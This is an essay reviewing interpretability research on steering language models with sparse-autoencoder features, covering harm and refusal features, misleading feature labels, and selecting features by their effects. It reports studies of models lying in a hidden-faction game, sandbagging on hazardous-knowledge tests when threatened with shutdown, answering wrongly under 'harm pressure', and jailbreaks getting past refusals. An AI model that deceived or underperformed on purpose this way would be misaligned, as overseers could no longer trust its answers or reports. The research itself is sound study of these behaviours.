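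These results support the toy model's assumption of a steep slope. They don't show that the same feature also promotes the harmful act, which is the other half of the dual role. None of these experiments gave a model a harmful option partway through a task.

### A link that depends on layer, model and training

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how similar the harmfulness and refusal directions are at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They are most similar around layer 12 and nearly unrelated in late layers. Steering towards harmfulness in a middle layer therefore also steers the model partly towards refusal, while doing so in a late layer may not. Anthropic steered the unsafe-code feature at an intermediate layer, where harmfulness and refusal should be strongly linked if Mythos Preview resembles Llama.

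The link between recognising harm and refusing can also fail. Chua and colleagues found that under jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, a model can recognise that the text it is producing is harmful and still not refuse, apparently because it has already committed to an answer. They trained models so that harmful requests activate both the harm-recognition and refusal directions, and harmless requests activate neither. This reduced the average success rate of jailbreaks by a factor of 4.67 on Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 on Qwen-2.5-7B, without making the models refuse more harmless requests. If developers adopt such training, reversals may become more common, since anything that increases harm recognition would also increase refusal.

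Models differ in what their refusals depend on. Reblitz-Richardson took pairs of matched requests, copied only the moral content of the activations from one to the other, and measured how much of the full effect this produced. In OLMo-3, it produced about 24% of the effect on refusal but 66% of the effect on moral judgement. Copying a single harm direction affected refusal about as much as copying the broader moral content. In Llama, copying the moral content produced 85% of the effect on refusal, while copying the harm direction alone produced 59%. So amplifying a feature for something wrong but not dangerous, such as breaking a promise, might trigger refusal in Llama but not in OLMo-3.

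Most of the link between a feature and refusal seems to come from post-training. Reblitz-Richardson tracked OLMo-3 through training and found that its representation of moral content was essentially complete by the end of pretraining, but the direction that controls refusal had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its closest counterpart in the pretrained model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports compatible evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku, where finetuning appears to build a general "harmful requests" feature out of features for specific harms learned in pretraining. A feature such as "unsafe and risky code" could thus start out representing a kind of code and become connected to refusal later.

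### Wrong answers for a user with bad intentions

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, traced in more detail how harm recognition and refusal combine. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their two-option multiple-choice questions. When they put a statement before each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give. They call this effect harm pressure and present the work as preliminary.

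The model still represented the right answer, as a "correct answer" feature was more active on the correct option than on the wrong one in about 93% of cases. But the model's attention heads now picked out a different option.

An attention head is a part of a layer that copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. It computes a query vector from the current token and a key vector from each earlier token. It scores each earlier token by taking the dot product of the query and that token's key, and copies mostly from the tokens with the highest scores. Because the residual stream is a sum of features, each score is also a sum, with one term for each pair of a query feature and a key feature.

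Normally, a query feature for needing an answer combines with the "correct answer" key feature to give a high score, so the head copies the right option. Under harm pressure, another query feature, which the researchers call "refuse and redirect", also becomes active. In ordinary text, it fires when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. It barely interacts with the "correct answer" feature, but its interaction with harm-detection features is strongly negative, 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs. It therefore lowers the scores of options that look harmful, which often include the correct answer when the user has bad intentions.

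In a made-up example, the normal interaction adds 3 to the correct option's score and the harm interaction subtracts 4. The correct option ends up at −1 and the wrong one stays at 0, so the head picks the wrong one. Removing the influence of "refuse and redirect" would put the correct option back at 3. When Goel and colleagues suppressed that one feature, accuracy did return to 93%.

The researchers also turned up the harm-detection feature on the wrong option. In the made-up example, this subtracts 4 from the wrong option as well, so the correct one wins, −1 to −4. In the experiment, it restored accuracy to 81%. This is also a reversal, because amplifying a feature for detecting harm made the model more helpful to a user who had announced bad intentions. The feature lowers attention to whichever option it is active on, so its effect depends on where the researchers turn it up.

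If the simple picture were right, suppressing the harm-detection feature on the correct option should also have worked, but it did not work consistently. Goel and colleagues suggest that harm detection may involve several features across many layers, so suppressing one leaves the others in place. They also note that the SAE-like tool they used misses part of what interacts with the refusal feature.

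The study supports the link between harm recognition and refusal. In the toy model, the harm feature raises refusal by itself, but in the study it matters only when a refusal feature is also active, because the score depends on the product of the two. Before post-training, the model showed no harm pressure and answered every question correctly, which again suggests that the link comes from post-training.

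### One control signal with two jobs

If one feature can affect both an act and its refusal, it makes a poor control for either. Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) came to a similar conclusion in *REINS* while trying to make models refuse harmful requests framed as part of a plausible task, such as running a crowdfunding campaign. They argue that earlier methods use one direction or set of features both to weaken the harmful answer and to make a refusal available, but that different features may be responsible for each.

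Their method has two controllers. One finds the features that support the harmful answer the model has started to give, and sets them to zero. The other, only during the first part of the answer, adds to features that are active when a model writes refusals. They compared this with earlier SAE methods on 900 wrapped requests, which they had revised until the unsteered model, Qwen3.5-4B-Base, usually complied.

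| Method | Harmful answers | Clear refusals | Broken output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 90.3% | 3.7% | 0.3% |
| Amplifying refusal features only | 65.0% | 2.3% | 19.0% |
| Best earlier SAE method | 43.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% |
| Both controllers | 26.3% | 63.7% | 2.7% |

Part of the earlier methods' improvement came from output that had broken down, so scoring only harmful answers would have made these methods look better than they were. The combined method also had an unwanted effect, changing 26.4% of the answers to unrelated harmless prompts until the researchers added a gate that applies steering only to prompts that look risky.

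Suppressing the harmful features alone mostly produced safe answers without an explicit refusal, while boosting the refusal features alone produced more refusals but left many harmful answers. The first result resembles what happened when Anthropic suppressed the unsafe-code feature and the model continued in an ordinary way.

This shows that separate controls work better, but it doesn't show that any single feature has a dual role. Ding and colleagues found almost no overlap between their two sets of features, but their selection method made overlap unlikely. When they chose refusal features, they marked down any that were also active in harmful answers, which would exclude the kind of feature Anthropic describes. They also worked with a base model, where the link between harm and refusal may be weaker, since most of it seems to come from post-training.

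### Strength, context and the reversals left over

If the dual-role explanation is right, amplification should first increase a bad action in situations where the unsteered model almost never refuses, and reduce it from the start where refusals are already fairly common. Anthropic has seen both patterns, so it could compare the unsteered refusal rates to test this. Refusals should also account for most of the drop at high steering strength, as they often did in the credential transcript.

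The toy model is probably wrong at very high strength. It makes refusal ever more likely as strength increases, but Lee, Breck and Arditi found that the refusal signal in Gemma peaked when they pushed their features to about the highest activation seen in ordinary text.

A feature's effect should depend on context, specifically on which tokens it is active on. Chua and colleagues found that, in the models they studied, recognition during writing often comes too late. If Mythos Preview resembles those models, forcing an unsafe-code feature on only while the model writes a command should produce fewer refusals than forcing it on throughout.

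The most direct test would be to amplify the same feature before and after post-training. Before post-training, the model hasn't been trained to refuse, so it should do more of the bad act. Anthropic's finding that features' effects often changed during post-training is compatible with this, but it doesn't show whether features for harm went from promoting bad actions to preventing them.

This explanation does not cover some reversals. Amplifying "peaceful" and "relaxed" made Mythos Preview more destructive, but neither vector is related to recognising harm. Strong "anger" reduced blackmail in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model did a different kind of harm instead of refusing. A weak push on a tennis feature changed a Llama model's favourite sport to soccer, a case with no harmful act to refuse.

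It is harder to explain why Claude 3 Sonnet, which had refused to write a scam email, wrote one after researchers amplified a scam-email feature. In the toy model, amplification can only strengthen a refusal that is already likely. The model fits this result only if the feature supported writing the email more strongly than refusing, perhaps because it represented the text of scam emails more than the judgement that a request is a scam. That may be true, but the "scam" feature that made Gemma refuse has almost the same label, and researchers found the difference only by steering.

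## Second view: the label says when a feature fires, not what it does

In the dual-role explanation, the cause of reversals is inside the models. A second view is that the problem lies in the labels, which describe the texts that activate a feature and not its effect on the output. If so, many reversals are surprising only because people read a description of inputs as a prediction of behaviour.

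Labels can mislead in at least three ways:

- The label is wrong about what activates the feature.
- The label has the right topic but gives no direction. A "gender bias" feature might make a model biased, make it look out for bias, or just make it discuss bias.
- The feature tracks words about an act and not the act itself. Stories about liars contain words like "betrayal" and "deceive", but actual lies usually don't.

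### Twenty-nine features and four benchmarks

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested whether an SAE feature's label predicts the effect of steering with that feature. The researchers chose 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political ideology, all from the SAE that contained the Golden Gate Bridge feature. They steered with each one at nine strengths, from −20 to 20, and gave the steered model multiple-choice tests.

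Two benchmarks measured capability. MMLU covers general knowledge, and PubMedQA covers biomedical research. The other two measured bias. BBQ tests for nine kinds of social bias, such as age and disability bias, and a set of opinion questions covered abortion and immigration. The researchers sampled ten answers to each question, which left some noise in the results.

For all 29 features, accuracy on the capability tests held up fairly well between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range, which Anthropic called a "sweet spot". Ronge and colleagues object that the capability tests show only that steering did little damage, and that a feature with no effect would also pass. They are right about those tests, but the political questions show that some features had large effects within the range. Moving a "pro-life and anti-abortion stance" feature from −5 to 5 raised the share of anti-abortion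 answers by 50%, while a feature for left-wing ideologies lowered it by 47%.

Those two features did what their labels suggest. So did "neutrality and impartiality" and "multiple perspectives and balance", which tended to reduce bias in all nine BBQ categories when amplified. At a strength of 5, the "multiple perspectives" feature reduced age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7% compared with no steering, without reducing accuracy. The neutrality feature may have reduced accuracy slightly.

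Other results were harder to predict from the labels. Moving the "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 increased gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%, although the feature doesn't necessarily fire in contexts about age. The anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for the feature about immigration.

I don't think the immigration result shows that either label was wrong. Opposition to abortion and opposition to immigration often appear together in political text, so a model could well have learned to associate them. Anthropic also suggests that the concepts behind the features may be correlated. But no one could have predicted from the labels alone that the features would be associated, or how weak the immigration feature would be.

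### Discussing bias or being biased

"Gender bias awareness" is the clearest example of a label that doesn't show the direction of a feature's effect. Amplifying the feature raised the model's bias score, although the word "awareness" suggests it would make the model more careful. Anthropic suggests that the model may have overemphasised gender in its answers, which the benchmark then counted as bias. Anthropic also warns that automatic labels capture the topic of the activating texts but not necessarily the feature's "directionality".

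Another feature, "discrimination awareness", reduced anti-immigration answers by 25%, possibly because the model became more alert to discriminatory answers. The two features were tested on different benchmarks, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, the labels alone give little reason to expect one kind of awareness to increase bias and the other to reduce it.

The apparent direction of a feature's effect also depends on how it is measured. Amplifying "political neutrality and independence" raised the share of anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, the level Anthropic counts as neutral. The same feature raised anti-immigration answers by 24%. If these also started well below half, the model was again moving towards an even split, consistent with the label. But on a test that counted every anti-immigration answer as biased, the feature would have appeared to increase bias.

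*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared an activation-based score for finding relevant features with the measured effect of steering on the probability of an answer. The score and the effect had opposite signs for 50%, 43%, 21% and 40% of the pairs in four sets of results. A score with no information about the direction of the effect would have the wrong sign about half the time.

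However, the effects were very small. The researchers pushed each feature by only a quarter of its standard deviation, and the median change in the answer's probability was between 0.02% and 0.09%. They also tested numerical scores, not verbal labels. The result is relevant because a label written from activating texts is also based on when the feature is active.

The label "unsafe and risky code" may have the same fault. A label such as "recognising that code is unsafe" would have made the refusals less surprising, though it would have given no reason to expect that moderate amplification would sometimes make the bad action more common.

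### Coffee, coffins and cups of poison

In January 2026, Ronge and colleagues published an attempt to replicate Anthropic's feature work on an open model, Llama 3.1 8B. They used public SAEs for all 32 layers, with about 32,000 features each and labels written by OpenAI's o4-mini.

Much of the steering matched the features' labels. A coffee feature in layer 18 fired on coffee-related words in English, German and Japanese, and amplifying it changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. Amplifying a feature for regret and mourning made the model respond sorrowfully to a cheerful prompt about summer. Features for hypothetical statements and for lists also behaved as labelled.

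Other labels were wrong about which inputs make a feature fire. Besides the "coffee" feature that fires on "coffin", the researchers found a "Morocco" feature that fires on the letters "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals". A feature labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" also fired on camera exposure, and suppressing it removed the word "exposure" from a passage about photography.

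In these cases, the feature's effect on the output matched the texts that activated it, but the explainer model had described those texts badly. If the coffee label had been "words containing 'coff'", nobody would have been surprised that suppressing the feature changed "coffin" to "casket".

Some labels did not distinguish between features. More than 150 features across the 32 layers had labels that mentioned coffee. Three had the same label, "references to coffee", but fired differently on the same text and had different effects when steered.

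Layer 18 alone had five coffee features with slightly different labels. For each one, the researchers chose ten phrases that suited its label, such as "urban roast bar" for the feature about cafés and coffee culture. If the labels captured real differences, each feature should have responded more strongly to its own phrases than the other four did. Only two did. The feature for "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" fired on "cup of poison" but not on the word "coffee" by itself.

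The researchers present their examples as a warning against generalising, not as a representative sample, so the study doesn't show how common such faults are. Their steering comparisons also use a single random seed. When weakly steering the tennis feature produced soccer, it may only have shifted the probabilities enough for a different token to be chosen. That explanation is less convincing for a feature for "pigeons and airborne topics". When the researchers asked for an example of a bird, steering this feature changed the answer from a hummingbird to an American robin at three different strengths, and never to a pigeon.

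Steering can also confirm a label too easily. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) argues that the usual check, steering one feature at one typical strength, covers only one cell in a grid of possible tests. Results from other cells can change what the label should be. For example, amplifying a feature for the effects of coffee on health made Llama name coffee as its favourite drink at a coefficient of 5, but hot tea at 6.

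### A game that rewards lying

Deception is a harder case because whether a sentence is a lie often depends on something outside the sentence. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether features labelled as deception are related to lying.

The researchers adapted a party game in which players belong to secret factions. The model receives a prewritten transcript of the first five rounds and plays the hidden leader of one faction, who wins if the others elect it president. In round six, the other players demand to know which side it is on. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them. Each model played 2 to 30 trials, and all 38 models tested lied at least once. Some lied much less often than others. Grok 3, for example, lied in two of ten trials.

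The researchers then used public SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 to see which features were active during the lies. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive in most examples. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions fired reliably.

The researchers steered only one of the 38 models, Llama 3.3 70B, using a dashboard from the interpretability company Goodfire. To avoid political associations, they used a version of the game about snails and slugs. They tried more than 100 hand-picked features related to deception, identity and concealment, on a scale from −1 (fully suppressed) to +1 (fully amplified). The model, which was secretly the leader of the slugs, still lied about its side when the feature labeled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" was set to either extreme. Suppressing features about bananas did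 stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the tool could control whether a topic came up.

DeLeeuw and colleagues list three exceptions in an appendix. Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie but badly damaged the model's coherence. Amplifying a feature for "articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions that read like public apologies. And amplifying "people falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts where it was otherwise honest. At least one feature with a deception label could therefore cause lying, even though suppressing such features one at a time didn't prevent it.

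### What the failure to stop the lies can show

The game's prompt includes an instruction to play "ruthlessly to win". DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents any claim about spontaneous deception. It also makes the steering test harder, because steering has to overcome an instruction that makes lying the obvious move. A feature might affect lying in a less extreme situation and still have no effect in this game.

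The suppression tests have a more basic problem. If suppression means setting a feature's activation to zero, it does nothing to a feature already at zero. Most of the deception features the researchers checked in Gemma were inactive during the lies. If the same was true in Llama, suppressing those inactive features could not have prevented the lie. But the researchers read the activations in Gemma and steered Llama, so we don't know how many of the 100 suppressions changed anything.

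In the amplification tests, Llama 3.3 70B already lied in at least 90% of the trials it could play, so amplifying a deception feature had little room to increase lying. There was also no particular reason to expect amplification to make the model honest.

This model may also be unusually resistant to steering. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* reports that when researchers steer Llama 3.3 70B towards an irrelevant topic, it sometimes writes something like "wait, that's not right" partway through an answer and returns to the task, even though the steering is still on. Smaller models rarely do this. Such recovery could help explain why some amplified features had no lasting effect, but it explains less about suppression.

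The result shows that searching a list of labels for "deception" and turning down the matching features is a poor way to make a model honest, though Llama may still have a feature that controls lying. The method probably fails because the labels came from texts about deception. "I am a Snail" contains no words about deceiving anyone, and it is a lie only because of a role assigned much earlier in the prompt.

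A second experiment offers some support for this. DeLeeuw and colleagues gave Llama 149 prompts that tempted it to trade on inside information, and found that SAE activations separated the prompts on which it made the trade from those on which it refused. None of the four features they highlight has a label that mentions deception. The labels include "securities market regulation" and "quantity fields in structured data". Useful information may be stored under labels that nobody would think to search for. However, the prompts differed in wording, so the features may have responded to wording that made a trade more likely rather than to the decision itself. The researchers also did not steer with these features.

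### Deception features against emoticons

To know whether a deception feature has a special effect on deceptive behaviour, researchers also need to steer with features unrelated to deception. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) reports this comparison for sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test.

Llama 3.3 70B normally correctly answered 58.6% of 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Its accuracy fell to 15.6% when it was told that it would be shut down if it seemed too competent, and that it should get as many answers wrong as possible.

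The researchers steered the sandbagging model with 15 features at four strengths each. Five features were related to deception, sandbagging or testing, five to expertise or following instructions, and five were meant to be unrelated. One of the related features had the label "intentional misrepresentation of true capability or value for strategic advantage", which is almost a definition of sandbagging. They measured how much of the lost accuracy each feature recovered:

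recovery = (steered accuracy − 15.6%) / (58.6% − 15.6%)

*Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?*, a post about the same experiment, gives results for individual features. The accuracy column below follows from the formula.

| Change to the sandbagging model | Strength | Recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 15.6% |
| "Random selection probability word problems" (chosen as unrelated) | −1.0 | 26.3% | 26.9% |
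| "Intentional misrepresentation of true capability…" | −1.0 | 24.7% | 26.2% |
| "Japanese emoticons and cutesy text expressions" (chosen as unrelated) | +0.5 | 21.8% | 25.0% |
| A sentence telling the model it is not being evaluated | – | 83.3% | 51.4% |

Suppressing the sandbagging feature made the model answer better, as the label suggests. But the improvement was no larger than with a feature about probability problems, and only slightly larger than with one about emoticons.

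All three results are also close to what random guessing would give. The questions have four options, so a model that guessed would get 25% right, which the formula counts as a recovery of about 22%. The sandbagging model scored below 25% because it was avoiding correct answers. Any disturbance that made it worse at avoiding them would raise its accuracy towards 25%, even if the model was no more likely to use its knowledge to answer correctly. The added sentence raised accuracy far above 25%, so it clearly did more than disrupt the avoidance.

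Nguyen and colleagues interpret the results more favourably. They report that features related to sandbagging, deception, testing or answering multiple-choice questions accounted for 12 of the 14 highest recoveries. *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?* describes the results as mixed. Both accept that steering may merely have added "more targeted noise". The researchers had chosen a feature about random selection as an unrelated one. One could argue that it is relevant to a multiple-choice test, but it is easy to find a connection once the result is known.

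### Better labels for topics

One reply is that these problems come from the labels, not the features, and that better labels would solve them. The best evidence for this comes from *Steering LLMs?*, in which Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced automatic labels with tags written by people.

They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". For each post, they measured the share of tokens on which a feature was active, and used this to predict whether the post had a particular tag. They then matched each feature with the tag it predicted best, and steered Gemma 2 9B with the matched features. A language model judged how well the output incorporated the topic. By this measure, steering with a feature did almost as well as asking for the topic in a prompt.

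The pipeline also filtered features by their measured effect on output, but removing this filter made only a modest difference. So for these features, the texts that activate them predicted their effects. This is evidence against the strongest version of the second view, that a feature's activating texts and its effects are largely unrelated.

But part of the improvement came from choosing better features. The pipeline kept at most 50 matches from each run, out of about 131,000 features. When Jørgensen and Hansen went back to the original automatic labels, the features they had selected still steered better than random ones. A feature that tracks a topic cleanly seems easier to steer with, whatever its label. The tags are also almost all topics, for which direction hardly matters. Amplifying a baseball feature produces more text about baseball, whereas "bias" and "deception" could refer to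 a subject or to something the model does.

### Labels written from the output

Another approach is to label features by what they do, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried in two ways. One method multiplies the feature's decoder direction by the matrix the model uses to turn its final vector into token scores, to find the tokens the feature promotes most directly. The other amplifies the feature on a few random texts and records which tokens' scores change most. A language model then turns either list of tokens into a label.

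To test a label, the researchers steered the model with the feature and with two random features, then asked another model which of the three sets of text matched the label. Guessing would be right a third of the time. For residual stream features in Gemma 2, the second model chose correctly about 49% of the time with labels written from activating texts, and about 57% with labels written from promoted tokens. Combining both kinds of evidence worked best. The researchers also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features whose labels had passed their tests. The two labels were similar for 41% of these features and had no clear relation for 13%.

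Describing a feature's inputs better may not help by itself. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite a finding by Paulo and colleagues that labels scoring higher on several measures of how well they describe a feature's inputs tended to score lower on predicting the effects of an intervention. One reason Paulo and colleagues suggest is that a feature close to the output may have a simple effect, while explaining when it fires can require working out most of the computation before it.

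Better labelling would fix the three faults to different degrees. It should correct most labels that are wrong, such as "coffee" for "coff", because more varied examples or the tokens the feature promotes would reveal the mistake.

When a label doesn't give a direction, an output-based label helps only if it records whether the feature promotes or suppresses the concept. Gur-Arieh and colleagues didn't distinguish between the two, though their methods produce lists of both promoted and suppressed concepts. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* suggests that direction is often predictable. An attribution score, which estimates a feature's effect on the answer, had the same sign as the measured steering effect for all 380 pairs, even at steering strengths of two standard deviations.

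But that applies to the probability of a particular answer. A list of promoted tokens probably couldn't show whether the "gender bias awareness" feature makes a model more biased, because a biased model and a careful one might both use more words about gender. Someone has to steer the model and measure its bias, as Anthropic did, before a label can describe that effect.

Relabelling helps least with features that respond to words about an act. If a "deception" feature were accurately labelled as responding to stories about betrayal, people could see that they shouldn't rely on it to prevent lies. They would still need a feature that does prevent lies, and the SAE may not contain one.

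Some features may have effects that don't fit in a short label. Hoang and Chatterjee (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature in many contexts where it was active and compared the resulting changes in the model's token scores. If a feature had one consistent effect, the changes would all lie along one line, but this was rare. Features tied to fixed information, such as facts, more often had structured effects, though these usually spanned several directions. Features tied to operations that depend on context mostly had diffuse effects, so a label for such a feature would have to describe the contexts as well as the feature.

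## Third view: single features steer well when chosen by their effects

If labels written from activating texts are a poor guide to what features do, researchers can instead choose features by their measured effects. On this view, steering with a single SAE feature is a sound method, and the usual way of picking features is at fault. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers kept the model, the SAE and the steering procedure the same and got much better results by choosing different features.

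Choosing features by activation alone works badly. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can do SAE research on their own, reports that several agents found features that separated two sets of texts almost perfectly, but very few of these features steered reliably. Knowing a feature's effects can help. Goel and colleagues traced how a refusal feature influenced attention in Claude, then restored the model's accuracy by suppressing that feature.

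### Responding to a word and producing it

In an early example, *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) steered Gemma-2-2B with each of an SAE's 16,384 features in turn. They had the model write 896 short texts per feature and recorded which features were more active in those texts than in unsteered ones. One feature fires on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", but amplifying it made the model write the digits of years. Another fires on "say", and amplifying it makes the model more likely to write "hello".

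They picked the month feature as a striking case, but its effect makes sense because a year often follows a date. Similarly, a feature that fires on unsafe code could promote whatever tends to follow unsafe code, which might be a warning in a model trained to be careful.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) use this difference to define two measurable roles for features. Input features mainly capture patterns in the text the model is reading, while output features mainly change which tokens the model produces.

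Both measurements start from a list of the 20 tokens that the feature promotes most directly. Arad and colleagues compute this list from the feature's decoder direction, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did for one of their kinds of label. For the input score, they take up to 100 sentences in which the feature fires strongly and note the token in each where it peaks:

input score = peak tokens that are on the list / all peak tokens

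A score near 1 means the feature fires on the same words that its decoder direction points to. The output score measures whether amplifying the feature makes the model likely to write those words.

A feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Steering with it did nothing useful at low and medium strengths, and at high strength the model repeated "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 promotes the word "hair" and has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When steered with this feature at a suitable strength, the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

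Arad and colleagues scored 100 randomly chosen features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models, and few had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the layers, input scores were high and output scores were close to zero. In the last third, this was reversed. Features in the layers between scored low on both, so the scores are least informative about the middle of the network. Anthropic steered the Golden Gate Bridge feature at a middle layer and the unsafe-code feature at an intermediate one.

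### Filtering by output score

The selection takes one steered run per feature and needs no examples of the target concept:

1. List the 20 tokens that the feature promotes most directly.
2. Give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,".
3. Amplify the feature strongly, by ten times the activation of whichever feature is most active at that point.
4. Find the listed token that the model now ranks highest as the next token, and compute the output score.
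5. Discard the feature if the score is below a threshold.

The score is the difference that amplification makes to a quantity P:

P = (1 − r/V) × p

output score = P(steered) − P(unsteered)

Here p is the probability of the highest-ranked listed token, r is its rank among all tokens, and V is the size of the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, a token ranked second with a probability of 0.4 gives a P of almost exactly 0.4. The rank hardly matters for any token with a realistic chance of appearing, and P before steering is close to zero on a neutral prompt. The output score is therefore roughly the probability that the steered model will produce the highest-ranked listed token next.

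A threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the features. Even when these features were strongly amplified, the best word on the list had a probability of around 1% or less. Much of the disappointment with feature steering could come from trying features like these.

To test the filter, Arad and colleagues had the steered models write continuations of up to 20 tokens and counted how many tokens came from the feature's list. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 tokens per continuation without filtering and 1.1 to 1.4 for features with output scores above 0.9. Discarding the same number of features at random made no significant difference. Filtering also helped when they considered only later layers, so the improvement doesn't come just from removing features in early layers.

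This test is somewhat circular, because the same list of words determines both the score and what counts as success. AxBench is a fairer test, in which a language model judges whether steered text includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. On its scale from 0 to 2, filtering raised the average from 0.293 to 0.546 (an 86% gain) at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and from 0.387 to 0.470 (21%) at layer 31. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement because they compare their filtered scores with AxBench's published scores for SAEs, which were lower than their own unfiltered scores.

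The filtered averages also leave out the concepts whose features failed. Filtering can identify a feature that isn't worth using, but it can't provide a better one for the same concept.

Poorly chosen steering strengths may also explain some of the earlier failures. Jørgensen and Hansen, who found that the output score added only modestly to their own selection method, point out that AxBench used one strength for all features. They instead chose a strength for each feature. They support SAE steering as a research tool but still call it "controlled damage" to the model.

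### From words to ways of reasoning

Making a model write "hair" is much easier than changing how it behaves. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) chose features by their effects for five reasoning strategies, such as going back to correct a mistake or checking a conclusion by another method.

They selected features in two stages. For each strategy, they first compiled keywords that models often use when following it, such as "another" and "approach" for verification by another method. They kept a feature if at least two of the ten tokens it promoted most were keywords and it promoted those keywords strongly enough. This removed over 99% of the 65,536 features. They then steered with each remaining feature on a validation set of 50 partly finished answers, and a language model judged whether the next 512 tokens showed more of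 the strategy than an unsteered continuation. They used the feature that succeeded most often as the control for that strategy.

The first stage alone did much better than an earlier method that picks features by how strongly they activate on keywords. In a version of Llama trained for reasoning, 61% of the features it picked could control a strategy, compared with 33% for the earlier method. Fang and colleagues report this gap of 28 percentage points as a 28% improvement. In Qwen3-8B, the figures were 52% and 27%. The rest of the features it picked, 39% in Llama and 48% in Qwen, promoted the right words without controlling the strategy, so the second stage was necessary.

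Steering with the final features did more than insert keywords. In one example, the model was testing values of *m* one by one. When the researchers raised the keywords' scores, it wrote "another" and kept testing values, but when they steered with the selected feature, it looked for a different approach. On competition mathematics, the selected features increased the target strategy in 76% of cases on average, compared with 62% for a difference of averages and 41% for raising the keywords' scores.

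Subtracting a feature also reduced the behavior it is named for. Fang and colleagues suppressed the verification feature in the Llama model throughout its answers to the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model verified its conclusions about 9 times per answer instead of 13, a drop of 30%, and its reasoning became 14% shorter. Accuracy fell from 46.7% to 43.3%, but this is equivalent to only one of the 30 problems, too small a difference to show much about whether the suppression did harm. They call the analysis preliminary, and it covers one feature in one model.

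Selection by keywords would reject a feature for an abstract behaviour with no typical vocabulary, however well the feature steered, and the second stage only partly removes this limit. Honesty may have no typical vocabulary, since "I am a Snail" is a lie in one game and true in another. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) observes that existing ways of selecting and validating features don't generally distinguish abstract features from ones tied to particular tokens.

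### When the best control is not one feature

SAEs often divide a broad concept among several similar features, which is called feature splitting. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, argue that ranking features one at a time can therefore miss useful ones. They steered with sets of 100 to 1,500 features. Results improved at first as they added features, but then levelled off or got worse.

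They also kept the 50 highest-ranked features, replaced the next 50 with a random draw from those ranked 50 to 150, and repeated this 32 times. Some of the random mixtures steered better than the original top 100. They therefore add features whose directions are close to those of the top-ranked ones, giving less weight to those that are less similar. The gains were mostly small. The largest was in making Llama-2-7B less toxic, where the success rate rose from 80.8% to 85.3%, but on the same task Gemma-2-2B's rate rose only from 73.77% to 73.79%.

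Chalnev and colleagues measured the effects of 50,000 steering vectors and trained a linear model to predict those effects. Instead of steering with a target feature's own direction, they used the linear model to build a vector that should make the feature more active in the language model's output and change other features as little as possible. They rated the resulting texts for topic and coherence and multiplied the two ratings to get a score between 0 and 1. Over nine topics, the constructed vectors averaged 0.360, compared with 0.129 for the features' own decoder directions. For the London topic, the scores were 0.538 and 0.006.

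Both results support choosing features by their effects, but they cast some doubt on the claim that single features steer well. Steering with the London feature's own direction was a very poor way to produce text about London, even though the feature was good at recognising such text.

### Harmful features that behaved as named

Better SAE training might also help, since the usual objective ignores the model's later behaviour. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) used gradients to estimate, for each token, which layer's activations mattered most for the model's prediction, and trained one SAE on those activations.

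They then looked for features in Llama-3.2-1B that were more active on either helpful or harmful responses in a public dataset. They amplified and suppressed these features, and GPT-4o judged whether each steered response was better than the original. A win rate of 50% means steering made no overall difference.

| Change to the features | ScopeSAE | Standard SAE on one layer (TopK) |
|---|---|---|
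| Helpful ones amplified | 62.5% | 26.0% |
| Helpful ones suppressed | 35.0% | 34.0% |
| Harmful ones amplified | 35.7% | 50.0% |
| Harmful ones suppressed | 62.9% | 40.0% |

Amplifying ScopeSAE's harmful features made responses worse and suppressing them made responses better, as the features' names suggest. None of the four other SAEs in this test had features whose effects matched their names in all four cases. Both amplifying and suppressing the standard SAE's helpful features made responses worse, which looks more like general damage than control of helpfulness.

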